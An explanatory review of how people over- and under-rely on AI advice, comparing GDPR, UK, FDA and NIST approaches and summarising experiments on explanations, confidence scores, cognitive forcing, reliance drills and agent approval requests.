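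The ICO's guidance suggests using records of how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, and why, as evidence of how they review it. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, the ICO says their decisions may count as solely automated.

The second half of that test matters because reviewers should often agree with good software. In the hospital example, both recruiters rejected nearly everyone the software marked as unsuitable. The one who spent three minutes on each application could support her decisions with notes on the candidates' qualifications and a plausible record of her working time. The other would struggle to explain how she assessed a career history in 36 seconds.

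This makes the UK test better suited to judging the reviewer than the refusal rate the CJEU relied on. But it takes more work to apply and could encourage paperwork. If the hospital required a written reason for every decision, a hurried recruiter could copy the software's explanation into the box. An investigator would have to compare the recruiter's notes with the applications to see whether she had added anything of her own.

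### The FDA and doctors who can check the reasons

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or certain other medical signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
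- it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

Under the first condition, an AI system that looks for cancer in mammograms is a device, no matter how carefully the radiologist checks its findings. Automation bias matters mainly for other advisory software, such as a program that uses a patient's records to suggest a treatment.

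In the 2022 version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA used automation bias to interpret the third condition. It argued that doctors are more likely to accept the software's output uncritically when it gives a single, specific answer than when it gives a list of options. It also considered the bias more likely in urgent situations, because doctors have less time to consider other information. Software therefore failed the condition if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if its developer intended it for time-critical decisions.

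The FDA's reasoning is plausible, but the experiments with doctors described earlier don't test it. In the mammography study, for instance, nobody saw a list of possible grades, so the study can't show whether a list would have reduced mistakes.

The 2022 approach also gave developers an incentive to list unsuitable treatments. Suppose a patient's allergies and other medication leave only one suitable antibiotic. Software that named only that drug risked being regulated as a device, whereas a list would have looked safer to the FDA even if it included drugs that no doctor should prescribe for that patient.

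The FDA relaxed this position in revised guidance in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The developer's software can now name the one suitable antibiotic. But if it has wrongly excluded a better drug, the doctor sees no alternative that might prompt them to reconsider.

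In the revised version, the FDA loosened its rule on how many options the software shows. It still considers urgent decisions a problem, because a doctor who must act at once may not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

The FDA judges the fourth condition largely by what the developer provides. Its guidance recommends that the developer describe the software's purpose and intended patients, the data it uses, how its algorithm works, and the results and limits of its validation. These descriptions can show that a doctor could review a recommendation, but not that doctors do so, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the explanation. The guidance is not legally binding, but a developer that ignores it risks a dispute with the FDA over whether its product is a device.

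### NIST lists both errors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses over-reliance in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published in 2024. The profile adapts NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to systems that produce text, images and other content. One of the 12 risks it describes, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance, emotional attachment to an AI system and the mistake of treating it as human.

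In the same entry, NIST warns of algorithm aversion, where experts are needlessly averse to generative AI and may deprive themselves or others of its benefits. It also says that people may over-rely on these systems as the systems become more reliable, and that automation bias can make other risks worse. For example, a chatbot's invented legal citation does more damage if the lawyer assumes the chatbot is right.

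The profile suggests that organisations developing or using generative AI test people's proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities, involve users in testing, and monitor the results of people and AI working together.

NIST's advice also covers general chatbots used for everyday work, most of which fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. A law firm could use the profile to test whether its lawyers notice false citations and whether they discard correct ones. But the profile is voluntary and sets no maximum rate for either error. An organisation could adopt it and still know very little about how its staff use AI.

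### How the four approaches compare

| | What it regulates | Who is responsible | Main evidence | Does it recognise under-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | The decision | The organisation that decides, which can include one that supplies a decisive score | How strongly the outcome depends on the automated result | No |
| **UK Act of 2025** | The decision | The organisation that decides | What the reviewer contributed, including reasons for accepting or rejecting advice | No |
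| **FDA guidance** | The product | The software developer | The software's intended use and the information it gives doctors | No |
| **NIST profile** | The organisation's management of risk | Organisations that choose to follow it | Tests with users and monitoring of results | Yes, as algorithm aversion |

Under the first three approaches, an organisation faces fewer requirements if a person can, or does, independently review the machine's output. Employers and software companies therefore have a reason to overstate how independent the review is. The draft guidelines on the AI Act's exemptions partly avoid this problem, because a provider can't take a high-risk system out of that category just by requiring human involvement.

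An authority can read a developer's label without visiting a hospital, but it can't tell from the label whether a doctor or recruiter exercised independent judgment. The ICO's records of accepted and rejected advice are more informative, though they don't include the reviewer's answer before seeing the advice.

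## Do explanations and confidence statements help people judge when to rely?

Explanations help people judge AI advice mainly when they make wrong answers easy to spot. Otherwise, people who see an explanation tend to accept more advice, right or wrong. Confidence scores can steer people towards an AI's more reliable answers, but decisions improve only if people do better than the AI when its confidence is low.

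The hope is that explanations and confidence statements will help people judge when to rely on AI advice. If a recruiter can see that the software ranked a nurse low because it read her licence as expired, the recruiter can check the licence and correct the mistake. If the software gives its ranking a confidence of only 55%, the recruiter knows to read that application carefully. Regulators share this hope. The FDA wants doctors to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output.

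### Explanations that persuade people to agree

In early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that gave reasons than they did alone, but this doesn't show that the reasons helped them judge when to rely on it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that in nearly all of these experiments the AI would have done better still without the person. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their score. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) points out that the explanations in that experiment made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

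Suppose people answer yes/no questions with AI advice, and adding an explanation raises the share of right advice they accept from 70% to 80% and the share of wrong advice they accept from 50% to 65%. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If the AI is right about 90 questions in 100, people gain nine right answers and lose one or two. If it is right about only 50, they gain five and lose seven or eight. The explanation increases over-reliance in both cases, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would call it a success in the first.

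Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, classify book reviews the same way, or answer the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and some of them also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer for the reviews, and was a short written argument for the law school questions.

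On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

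The book reviews were an exception, as explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to be wary of the AI after seeing a few.

To test whether the quality of the explanations was to blame, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand for some participants. On the beer reviews, 53% of this group found the explanations useful, compared with 38% of those who saw phrases chosen by the AI, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

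Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people reasons to doubt the AI by highlighting the evidence for its second most likely answer as well as its first when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Rejecting doubtful advice helps only if the person can find a better answer. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews where its confidence was lowest, so a participant who ignored its advice on all 25 would have had to judge at least 19 correctly to do better.

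Newer work has not overturned these findings. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found that explanations raised scores only because people followed more of the advice, most of which was correct. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no explicit effect. These figures include design measures other than explanations, but designers still have little reason to assume that adding explanations will help.

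### When checking costs less than doing the work

The main challenge to this pessimism comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

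Their experiments used mazes with four possible exits. An invented participant can show how the account works. She earns 50 cents for each right answer, and the AI picks the right exit for 80% of mazes. She always gets the right answer when she solves a maze herself, which takes what she considers 2 cents' worth of effort for an easy maze and 15 cents' worth for a hard one. The AI may also show its route as a highlighted line, which takes 1 cent's worth of effort to check in an easy maze and 2 cents' worth in a hard one. Following written directions ("left, left, up") through a hard maze takes 10 cents' worth. If the AI's route turns out to be wrong, she solves the maze herself.

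| What she sees | Accept the AI's answer | Ignore the AI and solve the maze | Check the AI's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted route | 40 cents | 48 cents | 48.6 cents |
| Hard maze, answer only | 40 cents | 35 cents | not possible |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 cents | 35 cents | 37 cents |
| Hard maze, highlighted route | 40 cents | 35 cents | 45 cents |

The figures are her average gain per maze after subtracting effort. In the last row, for example, she earns 50 cents, from which we subtract 2 for checking and an average of 3 for solving. Solving takes 15 cents' worth of effort, but she does it only when the route is wrong, which is one maze in five.

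When someone solves an easy maze with an AI's help, highlighting the AI's suggested route hardly matters because she would have solved the maze anyway. In a hard maze, her best choice without an explanation is to accept whatever the AI suggests, including all its mistakes. Written directions take too long to follow to change that, but a highlighted route does because she can quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

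Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 people with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its route crossed a wall. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Accuracy in the large mazes also rose, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Written directions were no better than no explanation.

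In a further test, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake almost impossible to miss. Over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each received about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could still be a few per cent. Even so, the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

People also over-relied less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay in return for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The difference was worth less than 2 cents, but it fits the idea that people value an explanation for the effort it saves.

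One weakness of this account is that, without a separate measure of effort, almost any failure could be put down to the wrong level of difficulty. The researchers had predicted that highlighting would also reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, and when it did not, they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. They explain Bansal and colleagues' results in a similar way, proposing that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and the arguments about law school questions too hard to check. The researchers' last study partly supplies a separate measure of effort. Reports from Bansal and colleagues' participants also give the account some support. On the reviews, 17% of those who mentioned using the explanations said they had used them to check the AI, compared with 2% on the law school questions.

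The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. In hiring, by contrast, software can give a consistent reason for rejecting a good nurse. The researchers did not measure under-reliance, so they cannot say whether a highlighted route also helped people accept more right answers, though the rise in accuracy suggests it did not make them far too sceptical.

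The cost-benefit account also implies that it can be sensible for people to stop checking an AI that is usually right, which is a problem for human oversight. If the AI in the example were right about 98% of hard mazes, the participant would earn 49 cents per maze by accepting its answers and only 47.7 cents by checking the highlighted route. A recruiter who gains little from catching a rare mistake has a similar incentive not to check, but the nurse whom the software has misjudged would want the recruiter to check. An employer can give the recruiter more reason to do so by crediting her for the errors she finds.

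### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right. Suppose loan software marks 50 of its predictions "96% sure" and another 50 "64% sure". Its scores are calibrated if about 48 predictions in the first group and 32 in the second are correct. If only 40 in the first group are correct, the software is overconfident.

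Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. Since this software is right about 80 of the 100 loans, it could mark every prediction "80% sure" and be perfectly calibrated, but the loan officer would learn nothing about which loans to examine.

The more informative scores let him follow the 50 confident predictions and judge the other 50 loans himself. If he gets 40 of those right, he finishes with 88 correct decisions, eight more than the software alone. If he gets only 30 right, he finishes with 78 and would have done better to follow the software on every loan. In both cases the scores show him the right loans to check, but they don't give him the knowledge he needs to judge them.

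Zhang and colleagues found something similar. They asked 72 people to predict, from details such as age and occupation, whether individuals in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 individuals and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's after each prediction. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

When participants saw the AI's confidence score, they switched to the AI more often if the score was above 80%. Without the score, they switched about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The effect appeared even among participants who couldn't see the AI's answer when deciding whether to hand over the prediction. The scores worked in the sense that people relied more on the AI when it was more likely to be right.

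Yet their final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75% of the time, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people were usually struggling with the same case. When it was very high, they mostly agreed with the AI already, so showing the score could prevent few mistakes. Following more of the AI's confident advice probably reduced under-reliance slightly, but the researchers measured switching and agreement, which do not distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance.

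Zhang and colleagues withheld marital status, the most useful detail, from the AI to give some participants an advantage. These participants could see it and knew the AI could not. This did not significantly change how they used the advice or how accurate they were. A person may need much more than one extra fact to correct an AI's doubtful answers.

The same researchers tested an explanation, a chart showing how much each detail contributed to the AI's prediction. The chart didn't affect when people switched or how accurate they were, but only nine people saw it, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

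Bansal and colleagues did not include a group that saw the AI's answer without its confidence score, so they cannot say how much of the improvement over working alone came from the score. Some participants did use the score. One wrote of the AI, which the researchers named Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it."

That rule depends on how well the confidence scores are calibrated. The language model used in the review tasks produced badly calibrated scores, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct them with a separate set of examples before showing them to anyone. The rule also doesn't protect people when an AI is confidently wrong. For each kind of review, one of the AI's eight mistakes was among its 25 most confident answers.

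### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, which are less precise than numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues write that language models tend to use fluent, confident language by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

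| How the answer began | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 68% is far too large for that. People treated "maybe" almost as an instruction to ignore the answer, and they relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure".

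Hedging every answer could easily replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Suppose a chatbot begins 100 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 60 of them are right. If people rely on 4% of the answers, right or wrong alike, they accept only one or two of the 40 wrong answers but reject about 58 of the 60 right ones. If the chatbot begins the same answers with "I'm completely sure it's", people accept about 55 right answers and 37 wrong ones. Neither wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the chatbot uses it for every answer.

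The wording of a confidence statement is useful only if it varies with the chance that the answer is right, so someone has to estimate that chance. Researchers can do this from the probabilities a model gives to each word, or by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Ibrahim and colleagues call such methods promising but say that uncertainty remains harder to estimate for language models than for older predictive systems.

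People can read too much confidence into an accurate statement. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, "most likely" is an accurate way to begin its answer, but people who rely on such answers 84% of the time are taking the phrase to mean something stronger. A provider would have to test both its estimates and how users interpret the phrases that express them.

Some evidence suggests that signs of doubt in an answer can help people judge when to rely on it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of a chatbot's answer or added expressions of doubt. Only some of these methods led to more appropriate reliance. The results in the table cannot show which wording is best, because they measure whether people relied on an answer, not whether they ended up with the right one.

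### When chatbots give reasons and sources

Chatbots almost always include supporting details in their answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers train models to match people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses. Most chatbots will therefore give explanations unless designers remove them.

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. For example, an answer might state that Paris has not hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo.

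The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions and prepared answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. They varied whether each answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Each participant saw different kinds of answers, so the researchers could compare how the same people responded to each.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as they had in two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, so their effect on accuracy would depend on how often a chatbot is right. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. They should therefore improve accuracy, at least on yes/no questions.

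People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. This evidence is weaker, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. A provider can't count on a chatbot to contradict itself whenever it is wrong, but software could look for contradictions and point them out, which Kim and colleagues consider promising.

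The sources an AI gives can also mislead people. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources or made claims that their sources did not support, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. They also cite an experiment in which people using an AI search engine rarely clicked on the links. Someone who takes links as a sign of quality but never opens them may over-rely on an answer more than if it had no links.

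Explanations and sources both made participants more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a problem when a wrong answer comes with a convincing explanation, since a follow-up question might have exposed the error. However, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction made people more confident, though people who saw a prediction were slightly more confident than those who worked without AI.

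### What makes an explanation checkable

An explanation can be an account of how the AI reached its answer, such as Zhang and colleagues' chart, or an argument that the answer is right, which is what a chatbot normally offers. Kim and colleagues stress that a chatbot's argument need not describe how the model produced the answer.

Researchers call an explanation of how a model reached its answer faithful if it matches the model's real workings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an unfaithful explanation can be readable and persuasive and give people unjustified confidence. But faithfulness isn't enough for someone deciding whether to accept an answer. An accurate chart of what influenced an income prediction does not show whether the prediction is true. Conversely, a correct mathematical proof lets the reader confirm an answer even if the model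 reached it another way.

Faithful explanations are more useful for finding faults in a whole system. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Experts who could see how the model treated each factor suspected that the pattern was spurious. They could do this because they knew a lot about asthma and had time to examine the model's general rules, rather than having to decide quickly about one patient.

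For individual decisions, the successful examples gave people a way to check the AI's answer. They could look for a wall across the highlighted route or open and read the sources, much as a radiologist can examine a marked spot on a breast scan. Fok and Weld also argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer.

By this standard, a recruiter gains much more from the note "licence expired in March", with a link to the nurse's entry in the official register, than from "a weak overall match", which helps little however well it is written. If checking the link takes ten seconds and reading the whole application takes three minutes, she has a realistic chance of catching a mistake even when she is busy. A wrong note about the licence would also be less persuasive, because the register entry would show the error.

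Some advice cannot be checked this way, because no document can show in advance whether a nurse will do the job well or a borrower will repay a loan. An explanation can let the recruiter or loan officer verify the facts behind the prediction, such as qualifications or income, but they still have to judge whether those facts support the prediction.

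## Do measures that make people think or check first work?

In some experiments, making people think before they accept AI advice has reduced over-reliance, but it has seldom made their decisions more accurate overall. People who think harder reject more of the wrong advice, but also some of the right advice. The extra effort is therefore most worthwhile where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. There is less evidence for rewards, lighter caseloads and planted errors, and very little for the measures that researchers propose for AI agents.

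### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is interface design that makes a person think before accepting advice. Before AI designers took up the idea, doctors used similar methods, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they pause to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence.

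The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and overlooked it the rest of the time. It also suggested replacements, and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

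Some participants worked without AI and some saw its advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the participant saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

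The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong AI advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear from this experiment whether answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

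People with forcing designs caught many more of the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, their accuracy on those meals was 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately, so forcing probably increased under-reliance a little.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted their design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how willingly people accept it. But the lower trust could also be a result of doing better, since someone who has just caught an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

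Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. Among those who enjoy it, forcing reduced the share of wrong advice followed from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. They warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed. The share of right answers on meals the AI got wrong rose by similar amounts in both groups (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), but the gap was clearer on the full decision. Oddly, the people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

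### A test with a language model

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three measures on advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice that might be good or bad and answered again. One group got the advice unchanged. The others got it with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that didn't state the answer.

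The measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely on the AI less overall, even when it was right. Withholding the answer made people better at keeping their own correct answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. The disclaimer, by far the simplest of the three measures, was the only one that improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions.

Because every participant answered first, the experiment tested what the measures add to that step. It can't show how much answering first helps by itself.

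Other prompts may be better at drawing attention to mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions about a language model's answer helped people recognise flawed claims. Recognising flawed claims is closer to what an overseer needs than a general reluctance to accept advice.

### Answering first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. A recruiter who judges an application before seeing the software's ranking avoids this and leaves a record of her own judgment. But in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrest, answering before seeing the advice made no clear difference to accuracy.

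Newer research suggests that the benefit depends on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people had to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question, using documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

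With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than people who had it from the start. With only 10 minutes, people who had it from the start wrote better essays. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who started without it but did little for the others. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all groups.

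Zhi and colleagues measured essay quality, not how often people accept wrong advice. The people who "began alone" also include those who never had the chatbot. Even so, the result should concern an employer who wants recruiters to answer first but gives them 36 seconds per application. In that time, recruiters could give only a token answer. If they had enough time to answer properly, they would be doing much of the work the software was supposed to save.

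### When friction pays

Designers call anything that deliberately slows a user down "friction". It ranges from an extra click at an important moment, a form listed by Ibrahim and colleagues, to doing the task alone first. Whether friction improves decisions depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

Suppose loan officers accept 95% of an AI's right advice and 80% of its wrong advice, and a forcing step lowers these rates to 90% and 60%. Each decision is a yes or a no, so an officer who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The table shows the effect on 1,000 loans.

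| AI's accuracy | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 60 | +25 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 20 | −25 |
| 98% | 49 | 4 | −45 |

A forcing step that helps people using a mediocre AI harms those using an excellent one, because an excellent AI gives them more right advice to reject and fewer mistakes to catch. The break-even point of 80% comes from the invented figures but is consistent with the meal experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time and forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. In the lung pathology trial, under-reliance was already the larger problem, so making the pathologists more hesitant to accept the AI's advice would probably have lowered their accuracy.

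The calculation changes if the two errors have different costs. If accepting wrong advice costs the bank five times as much as rejecting right advice, the forcing step is worthwhile with a 90% accurate AI and breaks even at about 95%. A 30-second wait also adds more than eight hours to 1,000 decisions. With the 70% accurate AI, that comes to 20 minutes for each additional right answer, which a bank might consider reasonable for a mortgage but too long for a €200 overdraft.

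### Friction and advice in selected cases

An employer can avoid some of these drawbacks by making people think or check first only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest future work on software that predicts when this would improve a decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys effortful thinking.

Suppose the AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 loans marks 200 as doubtful, and is right on 120 of those and 780 of the other 800. If the officers face the forcing step only on the doubtful loans, they lose 6 right answers and gain 16, a net gain of 10. If they faced it on every loan, they would have a net loss of 25. The benefit of targeting doubtful loans depends on the AI's confidence scores being informative, and the officers would have no forcing step to protect them from the AI's 20 mistakes on the loans it did not mark as doubtful.

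Software can also hide its advice until the user asks for it, as in the on-demand design. This lets people practise working unaided, but Shaw and Nave found that people who ask for advice don't necessarily check it.

A stricter option is to withhold advice when the AI is known to be weak. The hospital could hide the ranking for nurses with foreign licences if the software often misreads those licences. This helps only if the recruiter judges those applications better alone than the software does, which the hospital would have to test.

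### Second opinions

A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes, as with biometric matches. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend an additional human review for consequential actions but don't report testing it. A second opinion from another AI can do harm if it confirms a wrong answer, as it did in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

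Having two people review every case doubles the work. Using the second reviewer only when the first disagrees with the software takes less work, but it can produce more mistakes than following the software alone. In the hospital example, the software was right about 90 of 100 applicants, the recruiter alone was right about 70, and they disagreed about 34. Suppose a second recruiter, also right 70% of the time, decides those 34 without seeing either opinion. She gets about 24 right. The first recruiter and the software were both right about another 63, so the hospital makes 87 correct decisions, three fewer than if it had always followed the software.

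To do better than the software, she would have to be right about more than 27 of the 34. The hospital should therefore choose someone who is especially good at contested cases, or give her information that the software lacked. She would also never see the three applicants whom the first recruiter and the software both misjudged.

### Rewards and caseloads

The maze and puzzle experiments found that people check more when they have more to gain from being right. Those experiments used tasks with known answers, which employers rarely have. An employer could instead have an expert recheck a random sample of decisions each month and reward staff for the share they got right.

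The effect of a reward depends on what it is given for. A bonus for each override would encourage recruiters to reject good advice, and a target for applications processed per hour would encourage them to approve the ranking without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and separating roles so that the person checking an AI's work doesn't benefit from its approval.

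Spatola (2026) makes a similar point about public officials in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He argues that deferring to the machine becomes rational when officials are short of time and their managers reward speed. In his own experiments, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and those who had come to rely on the systems were worse at detecting even obvious errors when they later occurred. If that is right, a short trial at launch will underestimate the problem, and Spatola recommends testing officials again after they have used a system repeatedly.

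The case for limiting caseloads rests mostly on common sense. Experiments on time pressure have given mixed results, and Zhi and colleagues' findings suggest that extra time does little good if people consult the AI first anyway. If a hospital gave its recruiter three minutes for each application but still showed her the AI's ranking when she opened each file, it might pay for five afternoons of work instead of one and get only slightly better decisions. The money seems better spent if she also gives her own answer before seeing the ranking.

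### Reliance drills

A reliance drill tests whether staff notice when AI advice is wrong. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly plant mistakes in the advice and see who follows it, much as companies test employees with fake scam emails. A language model can produce the mistakes. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to give a convincing false answer to a medical question, it attributed an unusual heart sound to the wrong condition.

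In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients. About once in every thousand emails, the AI inserts a small but important medical error. A doctor who tries to send the email fails the drill. Hunter and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- The system blocks the email, so that the false information never reaches a patient.
- Doctors can suspend the drills if they have an urgent message to send.
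- Investigators check afterwards for any harm, including to morale, and explain the purpose of the drill to the doctor.
- Where a planted mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, drills take place only in a separate training environment.

A doctor who fails would first get a simple warning, and might have to take a course after repeated failures. If many doctors fail, the fault probably lies in how the hospital organises the work, and Hunter and colleagues would consider changing the process or even removing the AI.

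They acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious or too sceptical, or drive them to use unmonitored chatbots instead. A drill that contains only planted errors can't detect excessive scepticism, because a doctor who rejects every draft passes. The hospital would also need to track how often doctors discard good drafts.

One planted error per thousand emails is also too few to judge an individual. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails on each of 220 working days would encounter about four planted errors a year. Even if she catches 80% of such errors, she has a 59% chance of missing at least one. A hundred doctors would encounter about 440, enough for a useful estimate of the hospital's overall catch rate. Drills are therefore better suited to finding weaknesses in a workplace than to disciplining staff. Mitchell and colleagues also favour planted errors, and suggest that a miss could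 trigger a break or a change of task.

Hunter and colleagues present no evidence that drills reduce over-reliance. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. If the third group accepted bad advice less often than the second but scored lower overall, the drill would have made them too sceptical. The closest evidence so far comes from a small experiment by Bahner and colleagues, which showed people an aid's failures during training.

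### Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and may ask the user's permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "approval fatigue" weakens this safeguard, because users who see one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

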